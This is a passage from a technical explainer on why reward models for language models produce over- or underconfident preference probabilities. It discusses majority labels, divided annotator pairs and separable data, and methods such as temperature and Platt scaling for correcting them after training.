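The problem also affects models that were not trained for the study. If a reward model's margins reflected disagreement, they would be smaller on divided pairs, and one could use small margins to find those pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the publicly released Skywork-Reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.494. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model with 70 billion scored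 0.400, which means the strongly divided pair usually had the larger margin. The four Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. A reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread did better than chance. All of these models are from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

Language models prompted to judge which of two responses is better behave similarly. They can declare a tie, but on MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators were divided, compared with 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on a winner and 42.6% of pairs they rated as ties. It also favored compliance when annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, choosing the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Systematic choices like these are worse than random ones for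 training or evaluating a language model, because they always work against the same group of people.

### How much of this is overconfidence?

The table of probabilities shows how confident the models were, but not how many votes their favored responses received. Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair. When they were divided, each response got at least one vote, so neither could have received more than 75%. The model trained on majority labels gave its favored response an average probability of 0.798 on these pairs, which is too high even if that response was always the majority's choice.

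However, that comparison is slightly biased against the model because the researchers sorted the pairs by the same votes that would be used to check the probabilities. If 90% of people would judge a pair the same way, at least one of four annotators will still disagree with that majority about a third of the time. The pair then counts as divided, even though 0.9 was the right prediction.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the true preference rate is 0.95 on half the pairs and 0.60 on the other half, nobody declares a tie, and a reward model predicts these rates exactly. With four votes per pair, the model and the votes would compare as follows.

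| Votes on the pair | Perfect model's average probability | Share of votes for the favored response |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Split | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Even the perfect model looks underconfident on the unanimous pairs and overconfident on the split ones, by 7 or 8 points in each case. So part of the gap between 0.798 and 0.75 could come from sorting the pairs by the same votes used to measure calibration. A fairer test would sort the pairs using two of the four votes and measure calibration using the other two.

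Sorting can't explain the more important result, which is that the models Zhang and colleagues trained gave similar average probabilities to split and unanimous pairs. The perfect model's average is 23 points lower on split pairs than on unanimous ones. For the trained models, the difference was at most 4 points, and one model's average was higher on split pairs. The size of the expected drop depends on the invented rates, but any model whose probabilities tracked real differences in agreement would show a drop.

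Accuracy gives another way to check whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against individual votes, so it is roughly the share of votes that went to the model's favored response. If a model is calibrated on average, its mean probability for the favored response should equal its accuracy.

| Reward model | Mean probability | Accuracy |
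|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.762 | 0.663 |
| MultiPref, all votes | 0.647 | 0.648 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | 0.688 | 0.678 |

The models trained on majority labels were overconfident by 10 points on MultiPref and 4 on HelpSteer2. The models trained on all votes had mean probabilities within 1 point of their accuracy. This comparison is rough because the mean probability includes pairs that most annotators considered ties, while tie votes have no winner and presumably don't count toward accuracy. Without those pairs, all four models look more overconfident, with gaps of about 14 and 6 points for the majority-label models and between 2 and 3 points for the others. The ranking stays the same, and it fits the mathematics of the training loss, which favors the true preference rate only if the data include the dissenting votes.

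The MultiPref model trained on all votes had a mean probability of 0.647, almost exactly matching its accuracy of 0.648. But it gave its favored response 0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on divided ones, and that response is very unlikely to have won the same share of votes on both. Unanimous pairs should be easier to predict, so the model's accuracy on them was probably well above 0.648. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs would then be below 0.648, making 0.663 too high for the divided ones. Training on all the votes seems to have corrected the average probability without teaching the model to distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones.

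### How the average hides the problem

Errors on contentious pairs can cancel out errors on the rest, just as errors can cancel out between topics. Suppose a reward model gives its favored response a probability of 0.80 on each of 350 pairs, and one person judges each pair. The judges choose that response on 90% of the 250 pairs where most people agree, and on 55% of the 100 contentious ones. Overall they choose it 80% of the time, so the ECE is zero, even though the model is overconfident by 25 points on the contentious pairs and underconfident by 10 on the rest.

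The prompt shows a pair's topic, but usually not whether people would disagree about the pair. With one judgment per pair, nobody can identify the contentious pairs among the 350 and check them separately.

The Brier score does reflect the difference, but only when the model is compared with a better one. The model that always predicts 0.80 scores 0.160, while one that predicted 0.90 and 0.55 on the right pairs would score about 0.135.

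Whether the model appears calibrated also depends on the share of contentious pairs in the test set. Only that share varies in the table; the model and the human preferences stay the same.

| Contentious share of the test set | Favored response wins | Verdict on a prediction of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.5% | Underconfident by 6.5 points |
| 29% | 80% | Calibrated |
| 50% | 72.5% | Overconfident by 7.5 points |

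The same reward model could therefore appear underconfident to a researcher who removed disputed pairs to clean the data and overconfident to one who kept them.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, and none of them varied only one.

| Study | Training labels | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers' choices | Choices from the same project | Close on helpfulness, slightly underconfident on mixed data |
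| Gleave and Irving | Human choices between Reddit summaries | Human choices, including news summaries | Well calibrated |
| *RewardUQ* | AI judgments | Answer key | ECE below 0.1 |
| Thies and colleagues | Varied by model | Answer key | Calibration tends to rise with accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Majority labels or all votes | Several human votes per pair | Similar confidence on agreed and divided pairs |

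The labels probably explain the most. A majority label records a 3–1 split and a 4–0 vote identically, so a model trained on such labels has no direct evidence that some pairs are closer than others. Crowdworkers' individual choices contain that evidence spread across pairs, since similar pairs will sometimes have opposite winners. This may be why the models in the two 2022 studies, which learned from human choices, did well on average. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this literature, the same change of labels, with the same base model and test pairs, took the mean probability on MultiPref from 10 points above accuracy to almost exactly equal to it.

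Neither a low ECE against an answer key nor the 2022 results contradict the results on MultiPref, where more than a third of the test pairs divided annotators. The 2022 studies pooled all their comparisons, and a pooled curve can look well calibrated whether or not the model recognizes the pairs people disagree on.

Model selection also affects calibration, though nobody has measured by how much. *RewardUQ* screened its training settings for calibration. Zhang and colleagues trained for up to ten passes over the data and kept the best-performing checkpoint, which need not be the best calibrated. That choice, rather than the labels, could explain some of the overconfidence of their majority-label models. It is less likely to explain the lack of a drop on divided pairs, because Skywork-Reward and Nemotron, which other teams trained and selected, showed the same pattern.

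## Why does training produce probabilities that are too high or too low?

In theory, a reward model should come out calibrated without any special effort. If a share q of people prefer A to B and the model predicts p, the expected log loss on one judgment and its slope are

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

dL/dp = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The loss falls as p rises toward q and increases once p passes q, so it is lowest at p = q. A model whose loss is close to the minimum also has probabilities close to q on average. By a bound in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021), a model whose log loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value has a mean squared error of at most 0.01 in its probabilities, or a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

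This argument assumes that each label is one person's judgment, that there are enough labels, that the model can represent every preference rate, and that the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Each assumption can fail in practice.

### Majority labels stretch the margins

Many datasets record only the majority winner of several votes per pair. A reward model trained on these labels minimizes its loss by predicting the probability that a majority favors A, which is further from 0.5 than the share of people who favor A. If 70% of people favor A, the majority favors A 78.4% of the time with three voters and 83.7% with five. The best-fitting reward margin therefore rises from 0.85 to 1.29 with three voters and 1.64 with five.

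| Share who prefer A | Margin from single votes | From majorities of three | From majorities of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 4.75 |

Training on the majority vote of three labelers stretches every margin by a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and training on the majority vote of five stretches it by roughly 2. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves a similar result for logistic regression when labelers vote independently with the same probabilities. With m labelers, training on majority labels inflates the scale of the fitted model roughly in proportion to √m, while training on every label recovers the correct scale.

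The theory was tested on two sets of images. One had 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels each. The other had 441 everyday images, with about 50 labels each, on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. Models trained on all the labels were better calibrated and more accurate on both sets. The choice of labels made little difference on the full set of everyday images, where annotators agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images.

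For reward models, the best evidence is Zhang and colleagues' comparison on MultiPref, where majority labels raised the mean win probability from 0.647 to 0.762. That corresponds to an increase in margin from 0.61 to 1.16, a factor of about 1.9. Taking the majority of four votes per pair, with ties broken at random, should increase margins by a factor of only about 1.5. Converting average probabilities into margins is crude, but the difference suggests that something besides the majority labels also made that model overconfident.

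### One label per pair

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes. At the time, the site had used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, so each model had appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. A reward model's training data typically compares each response only once.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how training can go wrong using three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. The first should beat the third 73% of the time, but a single comparison has only one winner, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the winner's margin grows to infinity. There is a 27% chance that the third response wins, and its fitted score is then infinitely higher than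 that of the best response.

In that example, each response has a score that can change independently. A neural network computes all scores from shared parameters, so a label can't change one score independently of the others. But if the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores still lowers the loss on every pair. Statisticians call such data separable, and *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) points out that the logistic loss then has no finite minimum point.

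The table shows a simplified model at different stages of training. The model ranks all its training pairs correctly and agrees with people on 80% of new pairs. At each stage, all pairs have the same margin.

| Margin | Implied win probability | Training loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.60 |

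The model is underconfident at first, calibrated at a margin of 1.39 and increasingly overconfident after that, while the training loss keeps improving. Its accuracy on new pairs is 80% throughout, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the miscalibration. *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2023) likewise describes how long training can ruin log loss but leave classification accuracy intact.

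Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove that training indefinitely on noisy labels leaves a model miscalibrated however much data it has, as long as it has at least as many parameters as examples. Its calibration error stays above a positive constant, and its log loss on new data goes to infinity. If training stops at the best moment, the calibration error shrinks toward zero as the data grows. That moment depends on the true preference rates, which developers don't know, so in practice they have to use the loss on held-out comparisons to decide when to stop.

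Overconfidence doesn't require separable data either. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident at every probability level, even with the correct formula and many more examples than parameters. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. It arises because part of each fitted margin is noise from the training labels, so the true margin is smaller on average.

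These proofs cover linear models, and the work by Wu and Bai also assumes normally distributed inputs. Fine-tuning a large language model is different, so the formulas can't predict how overconfident a particular reward model will be. The evidence from reward models themselves is indirect. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier observation that a reward model's held-out loss can rise after one pass through the data, so training for several epochs is one likely cause of overconfidence. But held-out loss also rises when a model's rankings get worse, so the rise doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse.

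### One score per response

Bradley–Terry gives each response a single number, so A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Human preferences don't have to follow this rule. If a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

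No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. If the data covers the three pairs equally, the loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score. Every win probability is then 0.5, which is underconfident by 17 points, and more votes would not change it.

Differences in noise between comparisons can make the probabilities wrong even when the preferences contain no cycles. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) gives a more general formula that divides the margin by a measure of how hard the two responses are to judge. Standard reward models set this measure to 1 for every pair. Sun compares this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker, and concludes that the scores are "not well calibrated", but does not test this claim.

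The criticism is weaker for differences between prompts than the comparison with games suggests. If people judge poems less consistently than arithmetic, a flexible reward model can give poems scores that are closer together. It can't make the same adjustment when difficulty varies between pairs of responses to one prompt.

Let A and B be the same essay, except that B contains a factual error, and let C be an essay in a different style. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer C to B. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that about 82% prefer A to B, which is too low, and that about 68% prefer A to C and 68% prefer C to B, which are both too high.

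| Pair | People who prefer the first | Best-fitting win probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 0.82 |
| A and C | 60% | 0.68 |
| C and B | 60% | 0.68 |

The model is underconfident by 8 points on the easy comparison and overconfident by 8 on each of the hard ones, however much data it is trained on. This resembles the results on MultiPref, where reward models were too confident about the pairs that divided annotators, but nobody has tested whether differences in noise caused those results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes Bradley–Terry as the special case in which every response's quality has a distribution of the same single-peaked shape, so it cannot represent a response that some people love and others hate.

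In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of what happens when inaccurate probabilities minimize the loss. They started with a language model that assigned probabilities to 12 possible outcomes of a simulated robot push. Its estimates of the chance of a hazard, such as dropping the object, were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points in new situations. They then trained it on comparisons in which a judge chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what happened in the simulation.

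Bradley–Terry training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in any of the 80 simulated versions of a situation. The researchers had calculated the minimum of the loss in advance, and the model ended up where that calculation predicted, so more comparisons would not have fixed the error. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

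Training can produce probabilities that are too high or too low when the judge prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to what happened. For example, three outcomes lie in a row, and the left and right ones each happen half the time, while the middle one never happens. When the judge compares left with middle, left wins if the left outcome happens, and middle wins if the right one does. Each outcome therefore wins half of its comparisons, and all three get equal scores. Reading those scores as outcome probabilities gives the middle one a probability of one third.

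The experiment shows that scores fitted to comparisons can be badly wrong as probabilities of something else, and that more data won't correct this when the minimum of the loss is in the wrong place. It doesn't show that a reward model's win probabilities are miscalibrated, because the pairwise win rates in this case are exactly right.

### Strong preferences and the third pair

Because margins add up, a Bradley–Terry model also implies probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that these probabilities can be very unstable when they depend on strong preferences. If A beats C with probability p and C beats B with probability s, then

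P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) / (p · s)).

In one example, the data has p = 0.99 and s = 0.02. Two trained models learn s correctly, but their values of p are off by about one percentage point in opposite directions.

| Probability that A beats C | Margin of A over C | Margin of C over B | Probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 3.90 | −3.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −3.89 | 0.67 |
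| 0.9999 | 9.21 | −3.89 | 0.995 |

The paper prints 0.96 in the last case, but its formula gives 0.995. The two models give almost the same probability for A and C, yet one gives A and B about even odds and the other gives one of them a probability close to 1. When a probability is close to 1, changing it slightly requires a large change in margin, and that whole change carries over to the margin between A and B. At p = 0.99, the probability for A and B changes about 22 times as fast as p.

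Limited data makes errors of this size likely. If A's true win rate against C is 0.99, A has a 37% chance of winning all of 100 comparisons, and the best-fitting margin is then infinite. The error on the third pair can go in either direction, so strong preferences can cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested the prediction by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. In their synthetic data about dogs, cats and birds, the first animal won 99% of its comparisons with the second. They varied how often the second won against the third, and never compared the first with the third.

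As the second preference changed gradually, the trained model jumped from almost never picking the first animal over the third to almost always picking it. Some of the jumps did not occur where the formula predicted, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the language model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization. The experiment supports the general concern about instability more than it supports the exact formula. It also explicitly linked three options, whereas most responses in ordinary preference data are linked only by shared features.

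### Test pairs unlike the training pairs

Results about minimizing log loss assume that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. This assumption fails when a developer applies a reward model to new topics, or when optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the training data didn't contain. If a model has learned to add 0.01 to the score for each extra word, and two responses otherwise score the same, a difference of 50 words gives a margin of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62 that people prefer the longer one. A difference of 500 words gives a margin of 5 and a probability of 0.993, which is too high if people stop caring about extra length after the first hundred words. The probability would be too low if a feature mattered more to people in the new setting than in the training data.

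Distribution shift is a plausible cause of miscalibration in reward models, but nobody has properly measured its effect. Gleave and Irving's model stayed well calibrated when it moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, so a change of text doesn't always harm calibration. Tests on answer-key benchmarks change both the kind of text and the meaning of the label, so they can't isolate the effect of the text. Thies and colleagues evaluated every Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, but their main calibration chart covers only the ten best calibrated, so it shows little about how badly calibration can fail on unfamiliar data.

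### Why probabilities can end up too close to 0.5

Random label errors pull preference rates toward 0.5. If annotators click the wrong response 10% of the time, a pair on which 95% of people prefer A gets only 86% of its labels for A. Shen and colleagues tested this cause directly by flipping labels, which moved a reward model's probabilities toward 0.5.

Pooling data from people with opposite tastes also brings probabilities closer to 0.5, so a model can be calibrated for the whole population but underconfident about each group. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning rather than their average utility.

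Regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, can have a similar effect by keeping margins small. A common form penalizes large parameters. Wu and colleagues show that stopping training early has a related effect. In the table of growing margins, a model that stopped at a margin of 0.5 would be underconfident by 18 points. Bai and colleagues expect moderate regularization to improve calibration in their setting, but note that the best strength for calibration may not be the best for accuracy. Neither paper tested these effects on reward models.

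*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) analyzes the same conflict in regularized logistic regression. The setting that gives the best probabilities is generally not the one that best separates the two classes, so choosing a model by total log loss compromises between these two goals. The paper proposes choosing the model that separates the classes best and correcting its probabilities afterward. In one simulated example, its theory predicts that this lowers the final log loss by 2%.

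## Can the probabilities be corrected after training?

If a reward model's margins are all too wide, or all too narrow, by about the same factor, a developer can correct its probabilities without retraining it. The developer divides every margin by a single number, fitted to human judgments that the model didn't see in training.

### Temperature scaling

The standard method is temperature scaling, which has three steps.

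1. Hold out some human comparisons and compute the reward margin Δ for each one, as the winner's score minus the loser's.
2. Find the positive number T that minimizes the average of −log σ(Δ/T) over these comparisons.
3. From then on, divide every margin by T before converting it into a probability.

A temperature T above 1 moves probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. Listing the winner first in every pair invalidates an ECE calculation but doesn't affect fitting T, because a pair's log loss is the same in either order.

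Suppose a model has a margin of 2.2 on every held-out pair, which implies a win probability of 0.90, but people choose the higher-scoring response only 70% of the time. The log loss is lowest when σ(2.2/T) = 0.70, so 2.2/T = 0.85 and T is about 2.6. The same T then applies to every other margin.

| Reward margin | Probability before | Probability with T = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
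| 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

In this example, only the third row is based on data. The other rows are correct only if the model's margins are all too large by the same factor.

Real held-out pairs have different margins, so a single T is a compromise. At the best T, the sum of Δ · (σ(Δ/T) − y) over all pairs is zero, where Δ is now the favored response's margin and y is 1 if that response won and 0 if it lost. Pairs with large margins therefore have the most influence on T. The model in the earlier reliability diagram predicted 0.90 on 60 pairs where the human rate was 0.75, and 0.65 on 40 pairs where it was 0.60. Correcting the first group exactly would require a T of 2.0, and the second a T of 1.5. The best single value is 1.96, which changes the predictions to 0.754 and 0.578 and reduces the ECE from 0.11 to 0.01.

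### What one number can't fix

Rescaling the margins doesn't change accuracy or the choice of the best response among several candidates. (It does matter for the KL-penalized objective, where dividing the rewards by T has the same effect as multiplying β by T.)

Temperature scaling also keeps the margins in the same order from smallest to largest. Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 for finding strongly divided pairs on MultiPref depends only on that order, so it would be the same at any temperature.

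Temperature scaling therefore can't help a model that gives the same margin to pairs people agree on and pairs that divide them. The model in the earlier example predicted 0.80 on both kinds of pair, and people chose its favored response 80% of the time overall, so the best T is 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

If the model is also overconfident on average, temperature scaling fixes only the average. Zhang and colleagues' majority-label model on MultiPref had a mean probability of 0.762 and an accuracy of 0.663, which suggests a temperature of about 1.7. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that this temperature would lower the model's probability from 0.786 to 0.68 on agreed pairs and from 0.798 to 0.69 on divided ones. The model trained on all votes has similar probabilities, so a fair comparison of training targets should fit a temperature to each model first.

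### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

Other methods allow corrections of a different shape. Platt scaling, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes as fitting a logistic curve to a classifier's raw scores, has two parameters. Applied to reward margins, it gives

p = σ(a · Δ + b).

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

Histogram binning groups held-out predictions into bins and replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency of wins observed there, without assuming anything about the curve's shape. In the reliability diagram example, 0.90 would become 0.75 and 0.65 would become 0.60. However, all pairs in a bin get the same probability. If the top bin covers everything above 0.75, margins of 1.2 and 5 both get a probability of 0.75.

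Isotonic regression fits the curve that best matches the data without ever going down. The usual algorithm sorts the predictions and merges neighbors whenever the higher prediction has the lower observed frequency. Here is an example with five equal-sized groups of pairs.

| Predicted | Observed | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
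| 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Isotonic regression in effect fits its bins to the data, and it can follow any rising curve. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), this flexibility makes it prone to overfitting small calibration sets. Platt scaling can work with less data if the true curve is logistic, but it is biased if the curve has another shape.

None of these methods solves the problem of divided pairs, because each one uses only the margin. Two pairs with the same margin get the same corrected probability, whichever correction curve is used. *Know What You Don't Know* describes a similar limit in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Their scores are often read as the chance of reaching a correct answer, but that chance depends partly on which language model will finish the solution, and the reward model isn't given this information. The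 researchers found temperature scaling inadequate. They replaced the model's output layer and fine-tuned it on measured success rates, so the correction could use the text as well as the score.

### Swapping the two responses

Swapping the two responses must still change a corrected probability from p to 1 − p. Platt scaling gives σ(aΔ + b) for one order and σ(−aΔ + b) for the other, and these add up to 1 only if b = 0. With b = 0.4, two identical responses would each have a 60% chance of beating the other.

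If annotators tend to pick whichever response appears first on their screen, a nonzero b measures that tendency, and a developer who wants only the preference between the responses should drop b. Including every pair in both orders when fitting forces b to zero. Binning and isotonic regression must also treat the two orders symmetrically, with bins that mirror each other around 0.5.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used Platt scaling with an intercept b on reward margins, which they describe as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If they had computed margins that way, every outcome would be a win and the best b would be infinite, so they presumably used the size of the margin and checked whether the higher-scoring response was the chosen one. An intercept is then compatible with swapping the two responses, but the probability jumps when the margin crosses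 zero. With b = 0.4, the slightly higher-scoring of two nearly equal responses gets 0.60, and a tiny change in either score can reduce that to 0.40.

### Keeping one score per response

A correction can pass the swapping test and still be unusable as a reward. Suppose responses A, B and C score 4, 2 and 0. The margin is 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C. Suppose also that an isotonic fit maps a margin of 2 to a probability of 0.75 and a margin of 4 to 0.80.

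| Pair | Original margin | Corrected probability | Margin that gives this probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

No three scores produce these margins. If A is 1.10 above B and B is 1.10 above C, A must be 2.20 above C, which implies a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.80.

Suppose a function g turns old margins into new ones. The new margins equal differences between new scores for every set of responses only if g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y) for all margins x and y. Among functions that never decrease, only multiplication by a constant has this property. Temperature scaling is therefore the only useful correction of margins that always leaves one score per response.

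The corrected probabilities may be accurate even if they don't fit a single scale, because human preferences don't have to fit one either. A nonlinear curve may predict those preferences better than Bradley–Terry does. A developer can use the corrected probabilities to decide which pairs need another human opinion, or to report an expected win rate. But the standard objective for training a policy needs a score for each response, and the correction gives only a probability for each pair.

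### Tests on open reward models

Few studies have tested these methods on reward models. Thies and colleagues' work on RewardBench 2 is one of the broadest measurements of reward model calibration, but they leave methods for correcting it to future work.

The clearest comparison of probabilities before and after correction comes from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examines how many labels a company must inspect to tell whether a paid annotator is being careful. That number depends on how evenly people are split on each pair, which the researchers estimated with open reward models. They suspected that the raw probabilities were overconfident, so they corrected them with histogram binning.

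The paper tested beaver-7b on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on Skywork's own set of 77,000 comparisons. It used half of each dataset to fit 30 bins with equal numbers of pairs, and the other half for testing. For both models, the corrected probabilities were closer than the original ones to the observed frequencies on the test half. The paper shows this in plots but gives no ECE, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

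Each PKU bin held about 1,400 pairs, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). But each model came from the same team as its dataset and had probably trained on many of these pairs. Reward models rank pairs they have trained on more accurately than new ones, so a correction fitted to those pairs would leave the model overconfident on new ones.

After the correction, most PKU probabilities were around 0.5, while most Skywork probabilities were much further from it. Liu and colleagues calculated that a company would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator on datasets with many close comparisons. Their calculation treats each corrected probability as the true preference rate for that pair, although it is an average over a bin of pairs. If a bin at 0.6 mixes pairs at 0.9 with pairs at 0.3, the average hides the clear preferences and the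 estimate is too high.

Peng and colleagues tested their reward model on RM-Bench, a benchmark with designated correct responses. They had trained the model on users' reactions in 186,000 conversations, and it outputs a score between 1 and 4. They fitted Platt scaling on half of the benchmark's normal-difficulty pairs and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half, compared with 8.81% for an older model, ArmoRM. They report no figures from before the fit.

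Some correction was necessary because the scores were not designed for the Bradley–Terry formula. About half of the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of those. The formula converts a margin of 0.2 to a win probability of 0.55, and the largest possible margin, 3, to 0.95. Its probabilities would therefore have been severely underconfident. An ECE of 2.76% shows that a fitted curve can convert the margins into good probabilities, at least when measured against an answer key.

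### Matching Chatbot Arena

Human votes on whole language models can also provide data for corrections. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *CHARM* that reward models score some language models much higher than their Chatbot Arena rank would justify. The overvalued models had typically gone through preference training.

The method, also called CHARM, starts with one overvalued model and one reference model. Their Arena ratings imply an expected win rate:

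P = 1 / (1 + 10^((reference rating − overvalued rating) / 400)).

Both models answer the same prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. The researchers then choose an offset c to add to all of the overvalued model's scores so that the average of σ(s_O + c − s_R) equals P, where s_O is the overvalued model's score on a prompt and s_R is the other model's. After adding c, they label the higher-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and train the reward model on the new labels.

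In the main experiment, the overvalued model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the reference was GPT-4o-mini. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave Gemma a win rate at least 32 percentage points above what the Arena ratings implied. After retraining on 20,000 relabeled prompts, the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, and from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat portion. Retraining on the same answers without the offset had almost no effect (70.0% overall), so the gain came from the correction. Win rates also moved closer to the Arena's for two language models not used in the fit. A reward model that initially had little bias became slightly less accurate, falling from 66.3% to 66.0%.

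Unlike temperature scaling, CHARM's offset can reverse the ranking of two responses, which is why it can improve accuracy. The offset is chosen to match the average win rate between two language models, but matching that average is little evidence that the probabilities for individual pairs are right. Suppose the two models are equally popular. The reward model gives the first model's response a 95% chance of being preferred on half of the prompts and a 5% chance on the rest, while people prefer it 40% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Both averages are 50%, so the best offset is zero, even though the reward model is far too confident and picks the less popular response on every prompt.

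The relabeling step also discards the probabilities that the offset was fitted to produce. If the corrected probability were 0.40 on every prompt, the overvalued model would lose every relabeled pair, even though people would prefer its answers 40% of the time. This might explain why emojis went from 2.4 times as common in winning answers as in losing ones to only 0.6 times as common after relabeling. Neither figure measures what people want, but the change is large enough that the correction may have overshot.

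### Different corrections for different prompts

When errors cancel out between topics, each topic needs its own correction. In the earlier example, a model predicted 0.80 for both mathematics and stories, while people agreed with it 95% and 65% of the time. Fitting one temperature to both topics gives 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Fitting each topic separately gives 0.47 for mathematics and 2.2 for stories, which removes both errors. Each response can still have a single score, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt and their scores are divided by the same number. This would generally not be possible with a temperature that depended on the pair, such as one for responses of very different lengths.

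CHARM provides some evidence that prompt type matters. Across six prompt categories, the measured bias (the gap between the two win rates divided by the stronger model's expected win rate) ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each category raised RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset.

The closest evidence on correcting probabilities comes from other kinds of models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately in each domain to probabilities stated by language models. For four models without special training, this reduced calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 and barely changed their ability to rank outcomes. The paper treats this as an upper limit on what a correction could achieve, since the method requires labeled outcomes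 from every domain where the model will be used.

### How much human data it takes

Temperature scaling needs little data for a rough correction. In the example with a margin of 2.2 and a true rate of 70%, chance alone would produce the following ranges in 95% of samples.

| Held-out pairs | Fitted probability | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 1.7 to 4.9 |
| 400 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 2.1 to 3.4 |
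| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 2.2 to 3.1 |

A thousand pairs are enough to estimate the overall scale to within about 3 points, but methods with many bins need far more. Splitting those pairs into 15 bins leaves about 67 in each, with a standard error of nearly 6 points per bin. Fitting a separate temperature for each of ten prompt types would need about ten times as many pairs to match the precision of a single temperature. Researchers often have fewer than a thousand. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) had 330 expert scores for fitting isotonic curves to the ratings of AI judges.

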